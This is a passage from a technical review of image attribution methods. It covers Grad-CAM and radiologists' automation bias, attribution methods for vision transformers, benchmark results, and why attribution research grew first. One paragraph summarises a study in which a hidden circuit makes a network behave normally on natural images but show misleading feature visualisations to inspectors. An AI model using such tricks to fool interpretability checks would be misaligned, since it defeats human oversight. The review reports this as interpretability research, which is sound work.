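A separate question is whether a map helps a doctor resist a wrong answer, which can be very persuasive. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Following an automated suggestion against the evidence is called automation bias.

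In a *European Radiology* study, Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested whether Grad-CAM maps make radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI recommendations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart: first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and then with both recommendations and heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category.

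In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own judgment. In the other half, they judged first and could revise after seeing it. Each figure in the table is out of 180 readings.

| Altered recommendation | Followed without a map | Followed with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the radiologist's judgment | 65 (36.1%) | 32 (17.8%) |
| Shown after the radiologist's judgment | 61 (33.9%) | 31 (17.2%) |

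The rates fell by about half. They fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the recommendation came first. The effects were smaller in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. When the recommendation came first, the estimated odds ratio was 0.56, which would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%.

This is the best evidence in favour of heat maps in medicine, but the design leaves two other explanations open. The radiologists saw the maps only in the last phase, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and could already have noticed in the previous phase that the AI made mistakes. Colin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for the same reason and gave each participant only one condition. A fairer design would have shown some radiologists the maps in the second phase.

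The errors were also artificial. If the maps still came from the network's original output, each altered recommendation came with a map for a different answer, and the mismatch could have alerted the radiologists. When a network makes a real mistake, the map explains that mistake and may make it more convincing. On the unaltered cases, AuntMinnieEurope reports that accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and maps. This rise combines the benefits of the recommendations and the maps, so it is weak evidence about the maps alone. The researchers stress that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that six readers are too few for firm conclusions about the effect of experience.

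### Doctors and patients looking at skin

A study of skin disease by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included a wider range of explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) lists four displays: the prediction with its confidence, similar pictures, heat maps of influential regions, and plain-language explanations from a large language model. Laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for various skin conditions.

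All the explanations made laypeople more accurate, largely because people deferred to the AI, which requires no understanding. A person who is right 60% of the time alone can reach 80% by copying every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time, without catching any of its errors. The written explanations were the most persuasive. They raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones.

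Clinicians were better at resisting wrong answers, and they did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. This conflicts with the mammography result, but the tasks differed, and the clinicians had to produce a diagnosis themselves instead of choosing a category. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu warns that the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The claim about beginners is well supported, but the experts in this study did better without an explanation, and the least experienced radiologists in Milan appeared to benefit most from one.

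Other favourable results in medicine have limited relevance to attribution maps. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. But that system combined text with marked regions, and greater trust helps only when the AI is right. A study by Gaube and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, found that doctors who weren't radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately when the advice came with annotations on the image. But an annotation can help a doctor by pointing out a finding, whether or not it reflects how a model reached its answer.

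The mammography and skin studies both support forming an opinion before looking at the AI's output. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists record their own reading first, and HospiMedica reports the same advice. In the skin study, people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming an opinion. In the Milan experiment, though, radiologists who judged first still switched to the altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases without a map, hardly less often than those who saw the recommendation at the start.

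## 2020 to 2026: attribution for vision transformers

In a convolutional network, a cell of a late feature map responds mainly to the part of the image around its position. Grad-CAM relies on this when it overlays a coarse heatmap on the image. In a vision transformer (ViT), the information at a patch's position in a late layer may have come from elsewhere in the image.

The network turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers, and every attention layer mixes the tokens. Token i receives

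o_i = Σⱼ A_ij v_j, with A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σₘ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q, k and v are learned linear functions of the tokens and d is the length of q. The attention weights A_ij in each row sum to 1. A skip connection adds o_i to the old token, so some of the original content stays. But after a few layers, a token that started as a patch of sky may mostly describe the bird next to it.

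The original ViT also computes class scores only from an extra class token, which has no patch of its own, rather than from an average over the grid. Grad-CAM still runs if one arranges the patch tokens in their 14 by 14 grid. However, the patch tokens' gradients are zero after the last block because the tokens no longer affect the scores, so the usual recipe takes them from the start of that block. Methods that hide parts of the image need no such changes.

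### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020, tracks the mixing. It averages the attention weights over a layer's heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), adds the identity matrix I for the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

R_l = ½ (A_l + I) R_{l−1}, with R₀ = I

The row of the final matrix that belongs to the class token is the map.

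Suppose there are two tokens with attention rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), and two identical layers. The rows of ½(A + I) are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.05, 0.95). After two layers, the first token's row is

0.75 × (0.75, 0.25) + 0.25 × (0.05, 0.95) = (0.575, 0.425)

By this estimate, 42.5% of the content in the first position came from the second. The calculation doesn't use class scores, so the result is the same for every class.

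Rollout also ignores the values v_j that the attention weights multiply. For example, the class token might give two patches weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If their values change the class score by −1 and 2 per unit of weight, the patches contribute −0.6 and 0.8, so the patch with more attention lowers the class score.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed the first problem in 2021. They weight the attention maps by relevance and by the gradient of the class score before combining the layers, to make the result specific to a class. Their maps don't keep the sign of the evidence. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) keeps it with a method called BiCAM, which sums products like the −0.6 and 0.8 above over the heads and the later layers. For a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse.

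The faithfulness test removed the 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important, then subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. A larger difference means a more faithful attribution.

| Pictures | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.382 |
| PASCAL VOC, two classes per picture | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.463 |
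| COCO, two classes per picture | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.441 |

Rollout trails Chefer's method by 0.07 on ImageNet but by more than 0.2 on pictures with two classes, which is expected because its map can't tell the classes apart. BiCAM's lead is less informative because its developers ran the test. They also softened the attention weights, so the map no longer uses the network's own weights. More softening gave a better faithfulness score on PASCAL VOC (0.490 instead of 0.463), but they chose the setting that made the map overlap most with the object.

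### Relevance rules for attention

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. The older rules are for layers that multiply their input by fixed weights. But in attention, the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, applies a softmax, and normalises the tokens.

AttnLRP splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. If 2 × 3 = 6 has a relevance of 6, each factor gets 3. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would give each 6, the same double counting that DeepLIFT showed on products.

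For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion. If z_j is the input to the softmax for token j, and R_j is the relevance of the resulting attention weight A_j, the rule simplifies to

R(z_j) = z_j · (R_j − A_j Σₘ Rₘ)

With inputs of 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If all the relevance is on the first weight, so that R = (1, 0), the inputs get relevance of 0.27 and 0, and most of the relevance is lost. Adding 1 to both inputs leaves the attention weights the same but changes the inputs' relevance to 0.54 and −0.27.

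Normalisation causes a subtler problem. Take y = a₁/(a₁ + a₂) with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, so y is 0.75. Scaling both inputs by the same factor doesn't change y, so the shares given by gradient times input, 3/16 and −3/16, sum to zero instead of to y. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant 4, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0 that do sum to y.

A simpler alternative also treats the attention weights as constants but sends all the relevance through the values. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) found that this kept 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% for the Taylor rule, although the Taylor rule located objects better on a standard ViT. Treating the weights as constants also leaves out what caused the attention. If a collar makes the network attend to a dog's face, the method credits the face but not the collar.

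### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the observation that a transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Leaving out the constant term, F(x) = L(x)x, and its derivative has two parts:

F′(x) = L(x) + L′(x)x

Suppose a layer computes L(x)x, where L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its gradient is L(x) + L′(x)x. The first term stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the second term swings between about −10 and 10 and dominates the gradient. DAVE drops the second term in every layer, which leaves one set of effective weights W(x) for the whole network.

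Maps made from these weights still show a grid that follows the borders of the patches. DAVE therefore computes W for 50 altered copies of the picture, each with some noise, a rotation of up to 20 degrees, a shift of up to a tenth of the picture's size, and sometimes a mirror flip. It then undoes each movement τₖ and averages:

DAVE(x) = x · (1/50) Σₖ τₖ⁻¹[ W(τₖ(x + εₖ)) ]

The patch borders stay in place while the picture moves, so averaging blurs the grid and keeps patterns that move with the object.

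Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps on two-by-two mosaics. The table gives the percentage of positive attribution on the right picture.

| Network | DAVE | AttnLRP | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| DeiT-B | 63.5 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| DINO | 51.3 | 37.5 | 50.0 |

The four networks have similar designs but different training. DAVE ranked first on all four, although the known answer is only approximate for ordinary networks. DAVE is weaker as an explanation of a single prediction. Like the constant-weight rule, it ignores how the picture affects the attention, and like SmoothGrad, it reflects many altered copies of the picture as well as the original.

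### Windows, merged patches and HiLRP

Many newer transformers don't let all patches exchange information directly in every layer.

| Network | How it mixes patches |
|---|---|
| Swin | Attention within small windows, which shift between layers |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a coarser summary of the other patches |
| MaxViT | Attention within local blocks, then across a sparse grid |
| MobileViT-v2 | A mixture of convolution and attention |
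| EfficientViT | Linear attention, which has no softmax |

None of these networks has a global class token, so rollout is undefined for them. AttnLRP lacks rules for some of their operations, such as merging patches, and software that applies it to these networks uses plain gradients for those operations instead.

HiLRP sorts the operations into four types and has one rule for each:

- Linear maps divide relevance in proportion to the contributions, with extra weight for positive ones.
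- Products of two activations send all of it through one factor and treat the other as a constant.
- Normalisation and gating treat the divisor or gate as a constant.
- Rearrangements, such as cutting the grid into windows, pass each token's relevance along unchanged.

Merging four neighbouring patches is a rearrangement followed by a linear map, so it needs no separate rule. A new network built from these four types needs no new derivation. The rules only partly cover MobileViT-v2, because it also normalises over the whole image at once.

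To check the result, Nishankar and colleagues divided the sum of the pixels' relevance by the class score. A complete map would give 1.

| Network | AttnLRP without the missing rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The zeros come from normalisation layers that no rule covers, as in the example of a₁/(a₁ + a₂). On those four networks, the highest point of the AttnLRP map still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of the pictures, so a localisation test would not have revealed the fault.

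HiLRP repairs the zeros but doesn't achieve completeness. The HiLRP paper proves that the four rules preserve relevance apart from constant terms and small stabilisers, and describes the loss at the pixels as a controlled deviation. On EfficientViT-B1, however, 87% of the score is missing from the map, so its values shouldn't be read as shares of the class score. The extra weight given to positive contributions is also adjustable, and it affects where the highlights fall.

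### Networks trained to explain themselves

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, build the explanation into the model. They replace the ordinary weighted sum of inputs x and weights w with

‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w)), where w has length 1

If B is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. If B is 2, a unit whose weights have a cosine of 0.9 with the input gives 81% of the maximum output, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gives 9%. The network can therefore produce high class scores only if training aligns the weights with the patterns that matter for the class.

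The output also equals w · x multiplied by |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹. Each unit is thus a weighted sum whose weights depend on the picture, and the whole network reduces to one set of weights W(x) for that picture. Multiplying these weights by the pixel values gives the map, whose values add up to the class score, apart from constant terms.

In Wróbel and colleagues' mosaic tests, the built-in maps of a B-cos transformer placed 79.7% of their positive attribution on the correct image, or 87.7% if the network began with convolutional layers. Gradient times input scored about 55% on the same networks. The best method on the ordinary transformers scored 65.8%.

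These maps require training a B-cos network or converting an existing network by fine-tuning. The alignment requirement also rules out some solutions that an ordinary network could learn, so it may reduce accuracy. Comparing the B-cos network with an ordinary one on the intended task before switching would show whether it does.

B-cos maps don't come from a separate procedure with its own approximations, but the mathematical limits on contributions still apply to them. The tent function from the earlier theorem equals 1 at x = 1, so W(x) is 1 there, even though the function is falling. The weights aren't unique either. For a picture (1, 1) with a score of 2, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both reproduce the score, and the network's layers determine which becomes the map. B-cos maps also show where the evidence is, but not which feature it is.

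DAVE raised the B-cos scores on the mosaics further, from 79.7% to 84.0% and from 87.7% to 88.4%. Its averaged map is tidier than the built-in one, but the higher score can't mean that it describes the calculation for a given picture more accurately, because the built-in map already described that calculation exactly.

### Rankings from convolutional networks

Most of the evidence about which attribution methods work comes from convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested whether it holds for vision transformers. They ran 13 methods on ResNet-50, a standard ViT and six newer transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. They measured faithfulness, localisation, stability, how concentrated each map was, and computing time.

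The rankings carried over only weakly from one network to another. For the pointing game, the rank correlation averaged 0.35 across pairs of networks and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the pointing game score, with a box around the object as the target. The second is the share of the map's total score inside the object's exact outline. VarGrad is the variant of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

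| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

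On average, the boxes covered 59% of the picture and the outlines covered 18%, so a random point would have scored about 0.6 against the boxes. Grad-CAM got a perfect score on Swin-B even though almost half of its map's total fell outside the object. No method exceeded 0.60 on the stricter measure, and VarGrad tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Both measures test whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network's computation.

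Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT under both measures. The HiLRP paper attributes this to the lack of a final spatial feature map, but the August benchmark found that the model has one, with 7 by 7 cells. The benchmark's explanation is that linear attention makes the features flatter by giving every cell access to the whole picture. That can't be the full explanation, because every patch in the standard ViT also has access to the whole picture, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there.

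Grad-CAM++ can also be unstable in networks with global attention. It weights each cell by a fraction whose denominator is the sum of two terms, and in these networks the terms can nearly cancel. With a numerator of 1 and terms of 2 and −1.99, the weight is 100, but changing the second term to −2.01 makes it −100. On the standard ViT, small changes to the picture altered Grad-CAM++ maps by 17.18 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. A few extreme pictures caused most of this change, as the median in a rerun was only 2.03. On MaxViT, the rerun produced no usable map for 78 of 100 pictures.

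Rollout was the most stable method on the standard ViT, with an instability score of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and its pointing score of 0.64 was close to chance. Software also affected the results. Plain Grad-CAM's instability score on the same network was 1.94 in the main test but 0.27 in the rerun with a different implementation.

Grad-CAM is the benchmark's recommended fast default for transformers without linear attention. It took an average of 27 milliseconds per map, compared with 11 seconds for occlusion. These timings may be unreliable, because SmoothGrad, which averages many gradients, is listed as taking less time than a single gradient.

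### HiLRP's comparison and the faithfulness measure

The HiLRP paper compares its method with 14 others on ten architectures and concludes that none of the older methods is reliable on every kind of transformer. It doesn't independently confirm the August benchmark, because the two papers share four researchers and most of the scores they have in common are identical, although one gives the sample as 100 pictures and the other as 1,000.

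HiLRP had the highest average pointing score on the eight transformers, about 0.91. In the paper's table, its scores varied more than LIME's (0.70 to 0.98, compared with 0.80 to 0.90), although Nishankar and colleagues claim that HiLRP had the smallest spread. On the standard ViT, eight methods beat HiLRP. The test pictures were easy, with large objects near the centre. A fixed central blob, the same for every picture, beat every method on two of the paper's other localisation measures.

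Both papers found that faithfulness correlation, a common measure, couldn't distinguish between the methods. It changes random sets of pixels and measures how closely the fall in the class score matches the attribution of those pixels. Across 118 combinations of method and network, average scores were between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23.

That comparison alone doesn't prove the averages are noise. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of an average would be 0.23/√1000, or about 0.007, so 0.085 would be far from zero. With 100 pictures, the standard error would be 0.023, which fits the noise explanation much better. The August benchmark has a sounder argument because it tested whether the methods kept a consistent order across the eight networks and found no sign that they did (p = 0.57).

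The averages were more likely close to zero because each step changed only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the picture. The HiLRP paper attributes them instead to the robustness of modern transformers, whose predictions hardly change when a region is removed, but the averages for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, were just as close to zero. The result is a good reason to distrust the measure at its default settings, but it doesn't show whether larger changes would separate the methods.

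The paper instead compares the maps with sampled Shapley values for image segments. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, the two were nearly equal, at 0.528 and 0.515. This supports HiLRP where Grad-CAM fails, at least with the filling the paper used to hide the segments.

### Larger models

In May 2026, Cedro and Chlebus examined whether larger models have better attribution maps in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained or fine-tuned nine convolutional networks and two transformers, with 7 to 303 million parameters, and applied five attribution methods. Their main score was the share of a map's top K pixels that fell inside the outlined region of the picture, where K was the number of pixels in that region.

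Larger models didn't score higher in most comparisons. On photographs of pets, the transformer with 86 million parameters scored 0.350 with integrated gradients, and the one with 303 million scored 0.328. With Grad-CAM, they scored 0.313 and 0.315. ResNet-101 did score higher than ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM, at 0.411 to 0.368.

These scores look worse when compared with chance. A random map would score about 0.30 on the pets, because the animals cover 30% of the picture on average. On chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, the outlines cover only 1.4% of the image, and every combination of model and method scored between 0.009 and 0.033. Yet most of the models separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80 or more. It is unclear from the scores whether the models relied on something outside the outlines or the maps missed what the models used. The study also doesn't cover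 models with billions of parameters.

### Images with text

CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, instead of scoring a fixed list of classes. It converts each into a vector and takes the cosine between the two. HiLRP holds the caption fixed and passes this score back to the pixels. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine, so HiLRP has to treat the cosine's divisor as a constant, as it does for normalisation.

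Nishankar and colleagues tried this on photographs of a koala, a panda and an owl. The koala picture had a similarity of 0.33 with its caption and 0.20 with "a photo of a car". The animal also received more positive relevance with the matching caption. They present these examples only as illustrations because HiLRP located objects less well on CLIP than in their other tests without labels.

The unrelated caption still has a similarity of 0.20, so its map divides up a score that has little to do with cars. Explaining the difference of 0.13 between the captions would show more clearly why the model prefers "koala". Other evidence on CLIP is also thin, because the combined ranking by Kowsar and colleagues has the problems described earlier. HiLRP also holds the caption fixed and gives no scores to its words, so it can't show which word a highlighted region matched.

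## Why attribution for images developed first

Research on the inside of neural networks is older than attribution. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept across many neurons. Attribution was not clearly the first method for images either. Feature visualisation, which generates an artificial picture that makes one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible, dates from 2009, the same year as the explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues. Simonyan and colleagues presented both feature visualisation and attribution in one paper in 2013.

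The claim that attribution developed first must therefore be about what happened after it began. It could mean that attribution has the most methods and papers, the clearest shared definitions, the most formal theory, standard software, tests that can refute a method, or the best record of use. Attribution clearly leads in theory and probably in the number of papers. It also got standard tests years before feature visualisation did. There is little evidence that it leads in proven use.

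### Counts of papers and citations

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a way to explain a model. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, which gives each part of an input a score. The review classed heat maps as a separate type, so attribution in the broad sense is at least as common as that result suggests. Most of the methods explained single predictions rather than whole models.

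Studies with users show the same preference. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that 58 studies used feature importance, 36 of them with no other type of explanation. Explanations based on the dataset appeared in 20 studies, examples in 14, and rules in 10. Eight studies used counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer.

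Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers on explaining AI systems for *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*. Of the ten computer science papers cited most often by the collection's computer science papers, eight are about attribution. They are the papers on LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, and the 2013 papers by Simonyan and colleagues and by Zeiler and Fergus. These eight papers receive 5.6% of the citations.

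The search terms favoured this result because they included "saliency" and "feature attribution" but nothing specific to feature visualisation, neurons or circuits. More than a quarter of the papers came from existing reading lists or a manual selection of heavily cited work, which reduces the bias somewhat. The ranking is also weak evidence about images in particular, because LIME and SHAP, the two most cited, work on tables and text as well. People may also cite the two papers from 2013 for their work on features rather than their attribution maps.

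Gomez and Mouchère (2023) call saliency methods "largely dominant in computer vision" in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*. This is an informed judgment rather than a count, but it agrees with the other evidence.

### Definitions, theory and tests

An attribution method returns one number per pixel, so researchers can define a property such as completeness and prove which methods have it. The axioms of 2017 and the impossibility theorems of 2022 both depend on this fixed form. Researchers still disagree about what a contribution is, but they can usually trace the disagreement to a specific choice, such as the baseline.

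Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, has a less settled vocabulary. Barez and colleagues report that researchers use "feature", "concept" and even "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. Two papers may describe their results in the same terms even though one shows that changing some neurons alters the output and the other makes the much stronger claim of having precisely identified the mechanism.

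Concept-based methods lie between the two. They relate a network's internal activity to ideas people can name, such as stripes or an enlarged heart. The table compares the four branches.

| Branch | What it returns | A check that can refute it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each part of one input | Randomise the weights and see whether the map changes | Shows where the evidence is, but not what it is |
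| Feature visualisation | An artificial picture for one unit | Compare how the network processes this picture and natural ones | May not show how the unit responds to natural pictures |
| Concept-based methods | How strongly a network encodes or uses a named concept | Change the concept's value and see whether the output follows | Someone often has to choose or label the concepts |
| Mechanistic interpretability | An account of the components behind a behaviour | Alter the components and see whether the behaviour changes | Often incomplete and hard to apply to large models |

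Attribution has more standard tests than any other kind of explanation. Nauta and colleagues describe six kinds of automatic test for whether an explanation is correct. Researchers had used all six with feature importance and five with heat maps. The most common test, used in 31 of the papers reviewed, removes or adds features one at a time, and its results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Another 18 papers used artificial data with a known answer. Only five randomised the model's weights, but that test was just two years old when the review period ended.

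Feature visualisation was not put to such a test until later. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how badly it can mislead. They added a small circuit to a trained image network, including a classifier that distinguished natural pictures from the artificial ones that feature visualisation produces. A unit that detected feathers still did so in natural pictures, but for artificial ones the circuit switched to a different signal, so the visualisation showed a doughnut. The same method could make the visualisation of every unit in the last layer show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

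This was deliberate sabotage, and attribution maps can be sabotaged too. A more worrying result came from Geirhos and colleagues, who studied ordinary networks. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. They found that networks process the two along largely different paths. Their check came about 15 years after the first feature visualisations, whereas the randomisation test came nine years after the first gradient maps.

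Mechanistic interpretability is harder to rank on this measure. Barez and colleagues define it as work in which researchers must intervene on a model's internals and make causal claims, so the method includes an attempt at refutation. An attribution map can be published without such an attempt. But Barez and colleagues also report that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility, and they count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems.

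### A narrow question with a cheap answer

None of these reviews measured why researchers chose attribution, so any explanation is partly conjecture. But the record shows what the methods required, what researchers could test them on, and when outside pressures began.

The best-supported explanation is that attribution methods can be applied to networks that are already trained. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) lists this first among the advantages of saliency maps, since most of the techniques don't require changes to the network's design or training. The history of class activation maps also supports this explanation, since CAM required retraining and Grad-CAM became the standard after removing that requirement.

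Concept bottleneck models, a concept-based alternative to attribution from 2020, first predict a set of named concepts from the picture, then predict the label from those concepts alone. A doctor can correct the value for "effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and see whether the diagnosis changes, which no attribution map allows. But in the original version, someone had to label every concept across a large dataset, and forcing all the information through the concepts could reduce accuracy. Later versions use a model such as CLIP to supply the concept labels, or add the concepts to a network that is already trained. Attribution methods already worked on trained networks, which is probably what helped them most.

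The speed of computing gradients is a weaker explanation than it seems for why attribution developed first for images. The first maps took only one backward pass, and anyone who could train a network already had the software. But the most cited attribution paper is on LIME, which is far slower than a gradient map. People were evidently willing to wait for a method that worked with any model. Speed may still matter for images, since many users apply LIME to tables, where a prediction takes almost no compute.

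Public data let researchers test attribution methods early. The ImageNet challenge supplied photographs, labels and hand-drawn boxes around objects, and Simonyan et al., Zhou et al. and Selvaraju et al. all reported how well their attribution maps located those objects. Researchers could therefore publish a new method with a score that reviewers understood and competitors could try to beat. In 2013, there was no comparable reference for what a hidden neuron should respond to. The boxes clearly influenced how researchers presented their methods, but we can only guess whether attribution research would have grown more slowly without them.

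It probably also helped that the question "Which pixels mattered for this label?" has the same kind of answer for every classifier and photograph. A student can propose a new rule, run it on a familiar network and compare the result with ten older methods. Accounts of a network's internal mechanism have no fixed format, and two accounts of the same network may share nothing that could be scored. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the many attribution methods that change only one step of an earlier one.

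Finally, attribution maps are pictures, and people find pictures persuasive. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that the "seductive allure of visualization" can make people feel they understand something whether or not the image is accurate. They point out that gradient methods naturally emphasise edges, which also attract human attention. A gradient map will therefore tend to look sensible even if it shows nothing about the model. This visual appeal would help explain why the maps are popular, but it is not evidence of their quality. It also can't explain why attribution outgrew feature visualisation, which produces more striking pictures and which Leavitt and Morcos criticise for the same reason.

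### Software

Standard software made comparisons much easier, but it came too late to explain the early growth. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, appeared in 2019, after nearly all the best-known methods. It let Casper and colleagues test many methods without writing any from scratch. Quantus, which appeared in 2022, collects evaluation measures for faithfulness, robustness, localisation and other properties, and applies them to maps from any method.

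Before such libraries existed, each team had to write its own version of its competitors' methods, and small differences between versions could affect the results. Those differences can still affect results, as the conflicting stability scores for Grad-CAM on the standard vision transformer showed, but a shared library at least lets others reproduce the same number.

The other branches now have software libraries as well. Feature visualisation has had Lucid, a widely used library, since 2018, and researchers who study the internals of language models have TransformerLens. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* covers 81 code repositories and sorts recent papers into feature-based, concept-based, contrastive and sample-based methods. Attribution differs in also having a library devoted mainly to testing its methods.

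### Funding, law and medicine

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and began funding teams in 2017. It asked for models that people could understand and that were no less accurate, and for explanations that would help users decide when to trust a system. Teams could use attribution, but they could also design models that were interpretable from the start or train deep networks to learn features that are easier to explain.

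Some legal texts also provide for explanations, but they don't require heat maps. Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied from 2018, states that people should be able to obtain an explanation of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and to challenge those decisions. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but isn't binding by itself. Article 22, the binding provision on such decisions, guarantees human intervention and the right to contest the decision, but doesn't mention an explanation. Other articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

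Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or law enforcement. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A heat map alone would hardly meet this requirement, because it doesn't show how an official or employer used the system's output. The article also doesn't cover most software that reads X-rays, since the Act lists medical devices in a different annex.

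These pressures can explain only so much, because gradient maps, CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and the first version of Grad-CAM all appeared before the DARPA funding began and before the GDPR applied. Demand could have contributed to the growth that followed. Nauta and colleagues found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, a steady rise from 2016, and a large increase in 2018. Jacovi found that growth outside computer science was strongest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The timing fits the funding and the law, but deep learning was also spreading quickly in those years, so the counts can't separate the causes.

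There is some direct evidence that researchers had the law in mind. Among papers classed as mathematics, an article on the GDPR and the "right to explanation" is one of the three that mathematical work in Jacovi's collection cites most. But citing a law in an introduction is easy, so the citations don't show that the law changed what anyone built.

Medicine's influence is better documented. Leavitt and Morcos list nine papers from 2016 to 2019 that applied saliency methods to medical images, and *xAI-CV* describes later uses for glaucoma, collapsed lungs and COVID-19. In Jacovi's data, the number of medical papers on explanation grew exponentially, and they cited computer science far more than computer science cited them. Medical researchers therefore seem to have mainly used existing methods. Medical applications also gave researchers a reason to keep working on attribution and provided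 some of its harshest tests.

### Many papers, little proof of use

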